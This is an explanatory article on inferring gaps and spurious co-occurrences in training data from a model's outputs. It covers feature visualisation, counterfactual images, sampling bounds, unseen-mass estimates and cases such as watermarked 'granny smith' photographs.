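# Using a Model's Own Outputs to Find Gaps in Its Training Data

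## What it means to audit training data through a model

Auditing training data through a model means studying what the model produces to draw conclusions about the images or text it learned from. People use this method when they cannot see the data or when there is too much of it to look through. The faults they usually look for are things that appear together by accident and things that are missing.

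An early example comes from image recognition. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) adjusted an image of random noise until a neural network that classifies photographs classified it as a chosen object. The images produced for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but they also included a weightlifter's muscular arm. *Inceptionism* offers a possible explanation: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it."

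That is a guess, and the post presents it as one. The post does not report checking the training photographs or name the dataset the network learned from, so readers cannot check either. The guess also contains two claims. The pictures support the first fairly directly, that arms often appeared with dumbbells in the data. They are much weaker evidence for the second, that dumbbells never appeared alone, because a network might well draw the arm even if a quarter of the dumbbells in its training data had been lying on a gym floor. The main problem for every method of auditing data through a model is determining when such a guess is right and how anyone could tell.

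### Two faults in a training corpus

A training corpus is all the images or text used to train a model. A standard one for image classifiers is the 2012 edition of ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, according to Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* page.

A spurious co-occurrence is a pair of things that appear together in the corpus although one is not part of the other. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* illustrates this with training photographs in which a skateboard very often appears with a person and the camera angle hardly varies. A coverage gap is a kind of content that is absent from the corpus or very rare in it. Skateboards without a rider are one such gap, so this example has both faults. A coverage gap can also occur alone, as when a photographer who only works in summer has no street scenes with snow.

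Both definitions concern the data, not whether a model learned anything from the fault. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) provides terms for describing what the model learned. Let C be the set of all images that contain a given object, such as a hummingbird, and S the set of all images that contain some other feature, such as a bird feeder. The feature is correlated with the class when it frequently occurs with the object but also occurs without it, so that some images lie in both C and S and others lie only in S. It becomes spurious when a classifier learns it as a feature of the class, and harmful when the feature alone, without the object, is enough to trigger the label.

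Neuhaus and colleagues' hummingbird example shows how a guess like the one about dumbbells can be checked. They optimised an image to excite one component of the network's evidence for "hummingbird", and got a feeder and no bird. In the training images, they found a feeder visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and part of one in another 15%. The optimised image had revealed a real co-occurrence, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the network had never seen a hummingbird without a feeder, since roughly 70% of the photographs showed no feeder. Even so, four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including two photographs with bees on the feeder. The comparison with the 2015 dumbbell pictures is imperfect because Neuhaus and colleagues deliberately look for small subgroups within a class, while the dumbbell pictures came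 from the class as a whole. They also found a harmful feature for the dumbbell class, but it is not necessarily an arm.

### How models keep traces of their data

Training repeatedly adjusts an image classifier's parameters until it gives the labels its developers want. Nothing in training marks which part of a photograph is the object, so the network can come to respond to anything that helps separate one class from the others. In photographs of birds, that could be a feeder as well as a beak. Features that every class shares, such as daylight, probably leave little trace in the network because they do not help separate the classes. Still, Mordvintsev and colleagues were surprised by how much of the information needed to generate images was present in networks that had only learned to tell them apart. An auditor can examine this information through feature visualisation, which starts with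 an image, usually noise or plain grey, and optimises it to excite a chosen neuron or class output.

Image generators have a more direct connection to their corpus because they are trained to reproduce it. The auditor samples ordinary outputs by giving the model a class label or, for a text-to-image model, a caption. According to *The Steering Budget* (2026), a property appears in the outputs in the same proportions as in the data if the model has learned that property well. A model can meet this condition for one property and not another. In the paper's own example, a generator of crystal structures matched its data on density but diverged from it on stability, which is sensitive to small errors in the structure.

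There is good evidence that even quite faint traces of training data appear in a model's outputs. *SpectralCanary* (2026) describes a way to put weak marks in images so that their owner can later tell whether someone trained a text-to-image model on them. Using 30 pictures from each model, the method distinguished models trained on marked images from models trained on clean ones correctly 94.8% of the time on average, across two model families and several changes to the training data. A mark designed to be detectable is easier to find than an accidental pairing of arms and dumbbells, so this figure shows that traces exist but does not give an error rate for an audit.

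A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across its whole training corpus. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) hypothesises that a model started from one random token will generate text in roughly the same proportions as its training mixture. Models also reproduce some passages almost word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared several ways of starting a model's output. With no prompt or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did when given the opening of a passage from the corpus, a standard way to extract memorised text. Ordinary sentences drew out much less; on one measure, the rate with corpus openings was 4 to 57 times higher.

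That result is a reason to use unprompted generation, in which a language model writes from an empty or topic-neutral start. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the model only the marker for the beginning of a text. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 models using 36 short openings that name no subject, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark. Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou hypothesise that these models' training made extensive use of exam data. The hypothesis is reasonable, but like the 2015 explanation of the arm and the dumbbell, it is an inference from the model's outputs.

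### Why anyone audits indirectly

The most common reason to audit training data through a model is that the developer has not disclosed the corpus. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The mean score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year, and training data was still among the opaque areas. Companies that release their models for download can also score low, as Alibaba (26) and DeepSeek (32) did.

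Legislation is slowly beginning to change this. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data under twelve headings, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is typical. It lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, categories too broad to reveal a coverage gap.

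The second reason is size. The same document mentions datasets of trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion English words, which would take a person more than 5,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. People can inspect smaller datasets directly. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs on average, and one person can look through those in about an hour, so it makes more sense to check a suspicion about dumbbells by looking at the photographs. Search and counting tools exist for very large corpora, but they require a query, and it is hard to write a query for something one has not thought of.

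The remaining reason applies even when the data is open and small. A fault in the corpus matters only through its effect on what the model learns, and models can learn different things from the same data. Neuhaus and colleagues measured this with a score that amounts to the probability that a classifier rates a real photograph of a class as more likely to belong to that class than a photograph showing only the spurious companion. A score of 1 would mean it always does. Among networks trained only on the same ImageNet images, the average score over 100 classes ranged from 0.630 to 0.882. A count of feeders in the corpus would have been the same for every network, so it could not have revealed this difference.

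An auditor can hope to learn only a little about a closed model's training data. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a rough profile of subject areas, languages and potential biases, which can serve as auxiliary information for fairness and safety assessments.

### Levels of access

What an audit can find depends on the auditor's access to the model. With what most authors call black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses "gray box" for slightly greater access, where the system also returns the probability of an output. Outputs are enough for an audit that generates pictures from captions. They may not be enough for one that relies on unprompted text, because a commercial service can give the model its own instructions or alter the text afterwards. Kwon and Zou used only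 openly available models for this reason.

An auditor who has the weights (the model's learned parameters) can run the model locally and control every setting. Feature visualisation normally requires this level of access, because the optimisation has to trace how each pixel affects a neuron inside the network. Most models that people call open offer no access beyond this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

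When a model's weights and training data are both available, an auditor can form a suspicion from the model's samples and then test it by examining the corpus, which is called a direct data audit. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that published a national model's weights, data and training code. Such releases are few but important, because a method for inferring a corpus's contents from a model's outputs can only be scored where somebody knows what the corpus contains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of leading commercial models have rarely, if ever, received training data.

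Access labels vary between papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access. Anyone judging a "white-box audit" should therefore check whether the auditors saw the corpus.

### Terms for drawing samples

A prompt is the input a model starts from, such as a question, a caption, or the first words of a passage. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Two settings change how the software draws each token.

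Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature T, a token with original probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T), so T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the next token has an 80% chance of starting a common subject and a 20% chance of starting a rarer one. The rarer subject's chance falls to about 6% at T = 0.5 and rises to about 33% at T = 2.

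Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens before each draw. With a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. This matters to an auditor looking for missing content, because the setting can cut out a subject that the model would otherwise have raised occasionally. Kwon and Zou used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which they describe as standard.

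A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, using different data and goals, so samples from the finished product carry traces of both stages. Input to an assistant also normally goes in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin and often includes a system prompt of standing instructions. The template has a large effect on the output. When Kwon and Zou put an opening such as "Let's think step by step." inside one, the models often replied by asking what the user wanted to think about. Without the template, the same kind of opening led to long texts on many different subjects.

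Image generators have a comparable setting, called guidance. Most text-to-image models make a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. With guidance, the model makes two predictions at each step, one that uses the caption (c) and one that ignores it (u), and the software commonly combines them as u + w(c − u). At w = 1, the result is c. Users often set w considerably higher because the pictures then fit the caption better, but the pictures also become more alike. If most of the dumbbells in a corpus come with an arm and a few do not, an auditor who uses strong guidance may see only dumbbells with arms.

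## What a presence or an absence in the samples can show

The corpus shapes the model, the auditor chooses a prompt and settings, and the software draws a limited number of outputs. Each step can make content rarer or more common. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in ten dumbbell photographs in a corpus shows no arm. The model might give such pictures a probability of 4% because it learned the usual kind better, and strong guidance might cut that to 1%. An auditor who then draws 50 pictures has about a 60% chance of seeing an arm in all of them. The samples only estimate the 1%, and working back to the corpus's 10% requires knowing how much the model and the settings changed the share.

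### Why something may be missing

Something may be absent from the samples for five reasons: the corpus may lack it, the model may not have retained it, post-training may have suppressed it, the prompt may not elicit it, or the auditor may have drawn too few samples. Only the first is a coverage gap.

A dropped mode is content that is in the corpus but that the model rarely or never generates. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) measured how many training images a text-to-image model needs to produce a recognisable face or art style. They took sets of 400 people or styles, counted the training images of each, and had versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, generate 1,000 pictures of each by name. Likeness began to rise at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the subject. A politician with 100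 photographs in the corpus would probably be missing from the samples, even when the caption names that politician. The estimate assumes that different people are about equally easy to learn, because Verma and colleagues did not retrain the models with more or fewer pictures of the same person.

Language models also lose rare content. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared the probabilities that models gave to sequences with the true probabilities in the language they were learning. The models underestimated the probability of real sequences, especially rare ones, and overestimated that of ill-formed sequences. Some of the probability had therefore moved from real but uncommon text to text that hardly occurs in the language.

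Post-training can hide content that the base model still produces, for instance by teaching an assistant to avoid a subject.

An auditor can easily demonstrate the effect of the prompt by changing it while keeping the model the same. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models to name mathematical theorems. The models generally named more distinct theorems when the instructions were clearer, when each request was for 20 theorems instead of 10, when the temperature was 1 instead of 0.7, and when top-p sampling was off. Each model's training data stayed the same, so a theorem that appeared only under the better prompt was not missing from that data.

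### How many samples are enough

An auditor can calculate the chance of missing a concept because they drew too few samples. If the concept appears in a fraction p of the model's outputs, n independent samples will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. A concept that appears in one in 1,000 outputs will be absent from 1,000 samples about 37% of the time and from 3,000 samples about 5% of the time.

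The same formula gives an upper bound on the share p of a concept that has not appeared in n samples. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, because a concept with a larger share would appear at least once in more than 95% of runs of n samples.

When the corpus is large, even a low bound on a concept's share leaves room for many images of it. Even if a model copied its training data perfectly, a concept that appears in none of 10,000 samples could still make up as much as 0.03% of that data. Some versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION2B-en, a collection of 2.3 billion captioned images, and 0.03% of that is 690,000 images. That is more than a thousand times 600, Verma and colleagues' highest estimate of how many images a model needs to learn a face. An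 auditor would need about 11.5 million random samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a concept that has 600 images in that corpus.

Asking the model for a particular class gives a much more useful bound. If 300 generated pictures of dumbbells all include an arm, the share of the model's dumbbell pictures without one is at most about 1%, which would be 13 photographs in an ImageNet class of 1,300. The bound applies to the training data only if the model reproduces the class faithfully.

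The arithmetic also assumes that the samples are independent and that the reader spots every instance. If the reader catches only half the instances, the bound is 6/n. If a language model lists 20 theorems in one reply, they are not 20 independent samples, because each name affects what comes next.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

The 3/n bound works for one concept the auditor has already thought of. To look for unexpected gaps, it helps to know how much of the model's output remains unseen. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types", and gives a formula for the simplest case. With K equally common types, the expected number still unseen after n draws is K(1 − 1/K)^n. If a generator produces 1,000 classes equally often, 1,000 pictures will miss about 368 of them.

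The Good–Turing estimate can be used even though real outputs are not equally common and the auditor does not know K. It divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the number of samples. The result estimates the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next sample will be of a type not yet seen. This works because if many types have appeared only once, there are probably many others of similar rarity that have not appeared.

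*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model is asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answers Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three answers appear only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 0.20. The example sets the true value at 0.21.

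That close match is partly due to luck. If one of the three answers seen once had come up again in place of one "Saudi Arabia", the estimate would have fallen to 0.13. Vipulanandan and colleagues call this sensitivity "fragility", and correct for it by pulling the estimate towards 0.5 when it depends heavily on types seen once. According to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on using AI for discovery, the ordinary estimate has an error on the order of 1/√n, ignoring smaller factors. That is about 0.26 for 15 samples, larger than the estimate, and 0.01 for 10,000.

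*NOVA* also specifies that the estimate refers to the unseen output of the current generator. Some of that output may be invalid, such as a theorem that does not exist. A low estimate therefore means that further sampling with the same prompt and settings will produce little that is new, but the corpus may still contain much more.

Li and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. They predicted how many new items further queries would produce, using a smoothed version of the estimate that combines the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on, up to a limit of six to ten times. ChatGPT-4o named 702 different theorems that they could verify, with an estimated total of 1,189. DeepSeek-V3 named 148, with an estimated total of 241. Llama 3B, a far smaller model, named 1,035, with an estimated total of 1,331. DeepSeek-V3's training data very likely mentioned more than 241 theorems, and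 its estimate was probably low because the model kept repeating the famous ones.

Li and colleagues tested the method by treating a half, a third or a quarter of the responses as observed and predicting how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions were close to the true number for every model tested. But these tests extend the sample by at most three times its size, whereas the published totals extend it by a hundred times.

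### Counting a generator's distinct outputs

If a generator can produce only a small number of distinct outputs, it must leave out much of a varied corpus. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) proposed estimating this number using the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above 50%, although there are 365 possible days. In general, repeats become likely once the number of draws reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities.

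The test has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the closest 20 pairs or so.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches.

If about half of all batches of s images contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² distinct outputs. For N equally likely images, the chance of a duplicate in a batch is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). This equals one half when N is about 0.72s², so s² is a slight overestimate.

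Arora and Zhang applied the test to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. One GAN, trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, produced duplicates in at least half of its batches of about 400 faces, which implies that it could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. Another produced duplicates that often only when the batches reached 1,000 faces, which implies about a million distinct faces. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs, so the networks had not simply memorised their data.

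CIFAR-10 is a dataset with 6,000 small pictures in each of ten classes. One generator trained on it repeated itself within 50 pictures of cars but needed 500 pictures of aeroplanes. The s² rule implies that it could produce about 2,500 distinct cars and 250,000 distinct aeroplanes. The photographs of cars may have been less varied, but there were as many of them as of aeroplanes, so an auditor would have been wrong to infer from the narrow range of generated cars that the corpus had few cars.

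The test can mislead when outputs are very unevenly distributed. If a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time, a batch of 20 will contain a duplicate more often than not, however varied the other 90% are. Blurry images also cause problems because people cannot tell whether two of them match.

### When a model matches its data

The estimates so far describe the model. They also describe the corpus, but only for properties the model has learned well, and *The Steering Budget* gives a procedure for checking whether the model has learned a property well. It sorts the training data into groups by something easy to determine, such as the class of a picture or the chemical elements in a crystal, and measures the property of interest in each group. It then does the same with the model's outputs and summarises the comparison in two numbers.

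Drift, written δ, measures how far the model's group averages are from the data's. Each group's value is the squared difference between the two averages, divided by the variance of the data within that group. Drift is the square root of the mean of these values, weighted by how often the auditor samples each group. A drift of 0.5 means the model's averages typically lie half a within-group standard deviation from the data's.

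The spread ratio, ρ, shows whether the model has kept the variety within a group. It is the variance within a group of the model's outputs divided by the variance within the same group of the data. A value of 1 means the two variances match. A value well below 1 suggests that the model has lost variety, so an unusual item missing from that group may well be a dropped mode. *The Steering Budget* also defines ρ as the square root of such a ratio, with the variances averaged over groups. A ratio of 0.64 under the first definition would be 0.8 under the second, so comparing published values requires knowing which definition each one uses.

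For the crystal generator described earlier, the correlation between the model's group averages and the data's was 0.985 for density, 0.879 for the plausibility of the chemical bonds and 0.488 for stability. That order matched the paper's prediction from a small pilot. The 0.879 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.97. For an image generator trained on ImageNet, the spread within classes was 0.96 to 1.14 times that of the data on every property measured. But these comparisons all use averages and variances, so a model could match the data closely on them and still leave out something that makes up one picture in 10,000.

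Calculating drift or a spread ratio also requires the training data. For auditors without it, *The Steering Budget* tests a substitute, which is to sample the model across many groups and treat the outputs as the training data. With crystals, this recovered the variation between groups to within about 6% as long as the requested groups overlapped with the training data. When the requests came from a region of chemistry that the training data did not cover, the estimated share of variation between groups was 0.15 instead of 0.97. This is a problem for auditors looking for coverage gaps, because they will often request content that the training data lacks.

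### Why something may be present

If something keeps turning up in the samples, the simplest explanation is that it is common in the corpus, as bird feeders were in the hummingbird photographs. But the model may also have given it too much weight in training, or produced it by recombining other things.

Models can reproduce repeated training passages disproportionately often. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) compared how often passages occurred in the training corpus with how often models reproduced them word for word. A passage that occurred ten times was reproduced about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Such repetition is common in web data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence occurs more than 60,000 times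 in C4, a large collection of web text. An auditor who treated frequencies in the samples as frequencies in the corpus would greatly overestimate how common repeated passages are and miss most of those that occur once. The 1,000-fold figure is for exact copies, though, and the distortion may be much smaller for whole subjects.

Image generators can also produce things that their data never contained. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. Its training data were simple black-and-white images, each with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. Some of the generated images had two of the same shape. Another model, trained on 5,000 good photographs of hands, produced hands with extra fingers.

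Aithal and colleagues explain that this happens because the network learns a smooth approximation of the data. An exact model would switch abruptly from one cluster of similar training examples to the next, but the approximation lets some outputs fall between clusters. In a test with simple numerical data, this happened less often when there were more training examples or the clusters were further apart. The invented outputs also fluctuated more during the last steps of noise removal. Filtering outputs by this fluctuation removed over 95% of the invented ones in the artificial datasets and kept 96% of the legitimate ones, but it requires access to the intermediate steps.

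Similarly, a long passage of text in a model's output is good evidence that the corpus contained something very similar, but weaker evidence that it contained that exact text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a language model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, and it still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. The surviving completions came from near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments and predictable patterns such as counting.

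### Why absence is weaker evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change an auditor's mind. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that before sampling there is a 20% chance that the corpus has a particular gap. If the gap exists, the content is certain to be absent from the samples. If there is no gap, the content still has a 30% chance of being absent, because the model dropped it, the prompt did not call it up, or for one of the other reasons above. The probability of a gap after an absence is then

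0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.2 / 0.44, or about 45%.

The absence has more than doubled the probability, yet it is still slightly more likely than not that the corpus contains the content.

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the 30%. Drawing more samples reduces only the part due to chance. Varying the prompt, or comparing models trained on the same data, can reduce other parts. If these steps lowered the figure to 5%, the same calculation would give about 83%.

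The example has so far assumed that the content can't appear in the samples if there is a gap, but models sometimes invent things, so we now give this a 2% chance. With no gap, the chance that the content appears is 70%. If it does appear, the probability of a gap falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.02 / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.7%. One clear appearance nearly settles the question because a model has few ways to produce something that was never in its data. An absence is weaker evidence, since a model can fail to produce something in its data for many reasons.

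This advantage shrinks when the content is a new combination of familiar parts. If a generator's training photographs show dumbbells only in people's hands, they still show thousands of other objects lying on floors, and the generator might well combine the two. If the chance of that were 30% instead of 2%, a generated picture of a dumbbell on its own would leave nearly a 10% probability that the corpus had no such photograph.

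## Visualising what an image classifier has learned

Feature visualisation keeps a trained network's parameters fixed and adjusts an image instead. Researchers also call it activation maximisation, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write it as a search for the image

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

where x is an image stored as a list of pixel values, and a(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron or class output. R(x) is a penalty, or regulariser, that grows as the image becomes less natural. The search goes as follows:

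1. Choose a class output or an inner neuron.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and record a(x).
4. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect a(x) − R(x).
5. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

The resulting image contains whatever raises the activation, even slightly, so an arm in a "dumbbell" image does not show how common arms were in the training photographs. The technique is also of little use for finding coverage gaps, since something may be missing from the image only because it adds nothing to the score.

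### Keeping the image readable

Without a penalty, the search usually produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for "bell pepper" that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like static to a person. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has about 155,000 numbers, and very few combinations of them look like photographs. Training only teaches the network how to respond to photographs, so many unnatural patterns may also activate a neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017) says that layers which shrink the image inside the network create checkerboard patterns in the pixel changes from step 4, but it does not fully explain the noise.

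One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly at every step. This suppresses the static but also weakens real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. Patterns that work in only one exact position then tend to disappear.

It also helps to have the software adjust something other than individual pixels. With a Fourier parameterisation, the software treats the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves and adjusts the strength of each, scaled so that the fine waves do not dominate. According to *Feature Visualization*, this changes which of the optimal images the search reaches, but not which images are optimal. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) covers further alternatives, including a pattern-producing network, which is a small network that calculates each pixel's colour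 from its position. Optimising that network's parameters tends to give smooth, connected shapes.

A generative model constrains the image most. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search is for the code that maximises a(G(h)) − R(h), so it can only reach images that G can produce. The results look much more like photographs, but some of what they show may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

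### Choosing what to excite

A classifier gives each class k a raw score a_k and converts the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_j), summing over all classes. Optimising an image for p_k can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores, and *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising the raw score gives better-looking images. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image with a high raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. They prefer to optimise log p_k, which equals a_k − log Σ exp(a_j) and so favours only features that distinguish the class from the others. Log p_k seems the better choice for an auditor who suspects that the classifier is using the background to tell two similar classes apart.

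An image optimised for a class output combines everything that raises that output. Visualising inner neurons can separate the parts, as it did with the hummingbird's feeder, but there are many neurons to look at. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of 2,048 features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced this layer with one that uses only 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. Two of the features for "quill" appeared to be a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background.

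Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use such pictures. They showed people five features of an unnamed class and asked which of three photographs matched it best. With the reduced layer, people chose the network's highest-scoring photograph 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the original layer and 33% for guessing. An auditor who looks at a few features from an ordinary final layer may therefore learn very little about the class.

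Inner neurons can also be hard to interpret individually. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

### Why one image is not enough

Searches from different random starting images often produce similar images, so an auditor may see only one of several things that activate a neuron. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron that, judging from a single optimised image, seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads and their eyes. A more varied set included images without eyes and suggested that the neuron detected fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

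Several methods make the visualisations more varied. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) sorts the training images into groups and starts each search from a group's average image, so it requires access to the training data. *Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and penalises similarity between them. The penalty can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, merely because they make the images differ.

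If every image in a varied set for "dumbbell" included an arm, that would be stronger evidence than a single image that dumbbells and arms appear together in the training data. The 3/n bound would still not apply, because optimised images are not random samples.

### Changing a real photograph

A counterfactual image starts from a real photograph and changes it until the classifier gives it a different label. The auditor can then compare the two and see what the classifier treats as evidence for the new class. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, search for the image x that maximises

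log p(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε

where x₀ is the original photograph, k is the target class and ε limits the total change. The exponent p determines how the change spreads. With p = 1, a few pixels took on extreme colours, and with p = 2 the whole background changed. Boreiko and colleagues settled on 1.5, which kept most changes on or near the object.

With an ordinary classifier, this search raises the probability of the new class without visibly changing the image in a meaningful way. Boreiko and colleagues therefore used a robust classifier, one trained on images deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Wong and colleagues also used robust networks for their main pictures, because pictures from standard networks are hard to read. Robustness reduces accuracy, from 76.0% to 57.5% in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison. The auditor also has to check that anything found with the robust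 classifier holds for the ordinary one.

Their best-documented finding concerns the apple class "granny smith". When they changed photographs towards this class, marks resembling text kept appearing. Almost none of the training photographs contained ordinary text, so they suspected watermarks and inspected the photographs by hand. Of about 1,300 training images, 90 had a watermark, 53 of them from iStockphoto, a stock-photo company. Other classes contain watermarks too, but this seemed to be the only one with so many of a single kind.

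The inspection was essential because an auditor who saw only the altered images might have guessed that the apples had stickers or price labels. It also showed that about 93% of the photographs had no watermark.

Boreiko and colleagues then added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs. In the results below, precision is the share of pictures labelled "granny smith" that show one, and recall is the share of pictures of granny smiths that get the label.

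| Classifier | Precision, original | Precision, watermarked | Recall, original | Recall, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 90.3% | 68.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The large fall in precision involves few pictures. The percentages fit a test set with 30 granny smiths, probably among about 30,000 pictures in all. If so, the ordinary ResNet-50 wrongly labelled 3 other pictures "granny smith" without the watermark and 22 with it. Its overall accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.3%, a loss of about 4,100 correct labels, or an average of four extra false labels per class. "Granny smith" received 19 extra, so the watermark does favour that class, but most of the added errors were in other classes. Boreiko and colleagues mention bow, safety pin and reel, whose shapes resemble lines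 in the watermark.

EfficientNet-B7 was trained on both ImageNet and JFT-300M, a non-public dataset. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that JFT-300M contains the same watermarks. That is possible, but ImageNet's watermarks alone could explain the result.

They found a second co-occurrence, in the class "white shark". Grid-like structures often appeared when they changed images towards this class, but not towards "tiger shark" or "hammerhead". One photograph of a coral reef gained a shark when changed towards "tiger shark", but only a grid when changed towards "white shark". This comparison makes it unlikely that the method draws grids whatever the target. They found that many of the training photographs included parts of the cages that protect divers. They describe the share as large but give no count, so this finding is less precise than the one about apples.

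Images changed towards "tench", a freshwater fish, sometimes gained human fingers or faces. These again came from the training photographs, many of which show anglers holding up their catch.

### Steering an image generator towards a classifier

Newer methods use a text-to-image model to keep the pictures realistic. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) connects Stable Diffusion to a classifier and optimises the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. These inputs are the starting noise and, at each denoising step, the embeddings of the caption and of the empty caption used for guidance. The method can produce counterfactual images for both ordinary and robust classifiers, but the auditor needs the classifier's weights.

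Augustin and colleagues used it to examine features that earlier work had marked as spurious. Exciting one neuron linked to "fiddler crab" added sand to a photograph, and suppressing it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly. They also maximised a feature of "great white shark" in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. Only the surface of the water changed noticeably, yet the classifier labelled both pictures "great white shark". The water surface is a different spurious feature from the cages, which shows that a class can have more than one.

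A misleading association may also come from the way a model encodes class names, rather than from what appears together in photographs. *DiG-IN* includes tests of CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", and it made the same errors on real photographs from the web. Augustin and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the way CLIP encodes compound names. An auditor who saw only the waffle pictures could easily have concluded that the training photographs caused the error.

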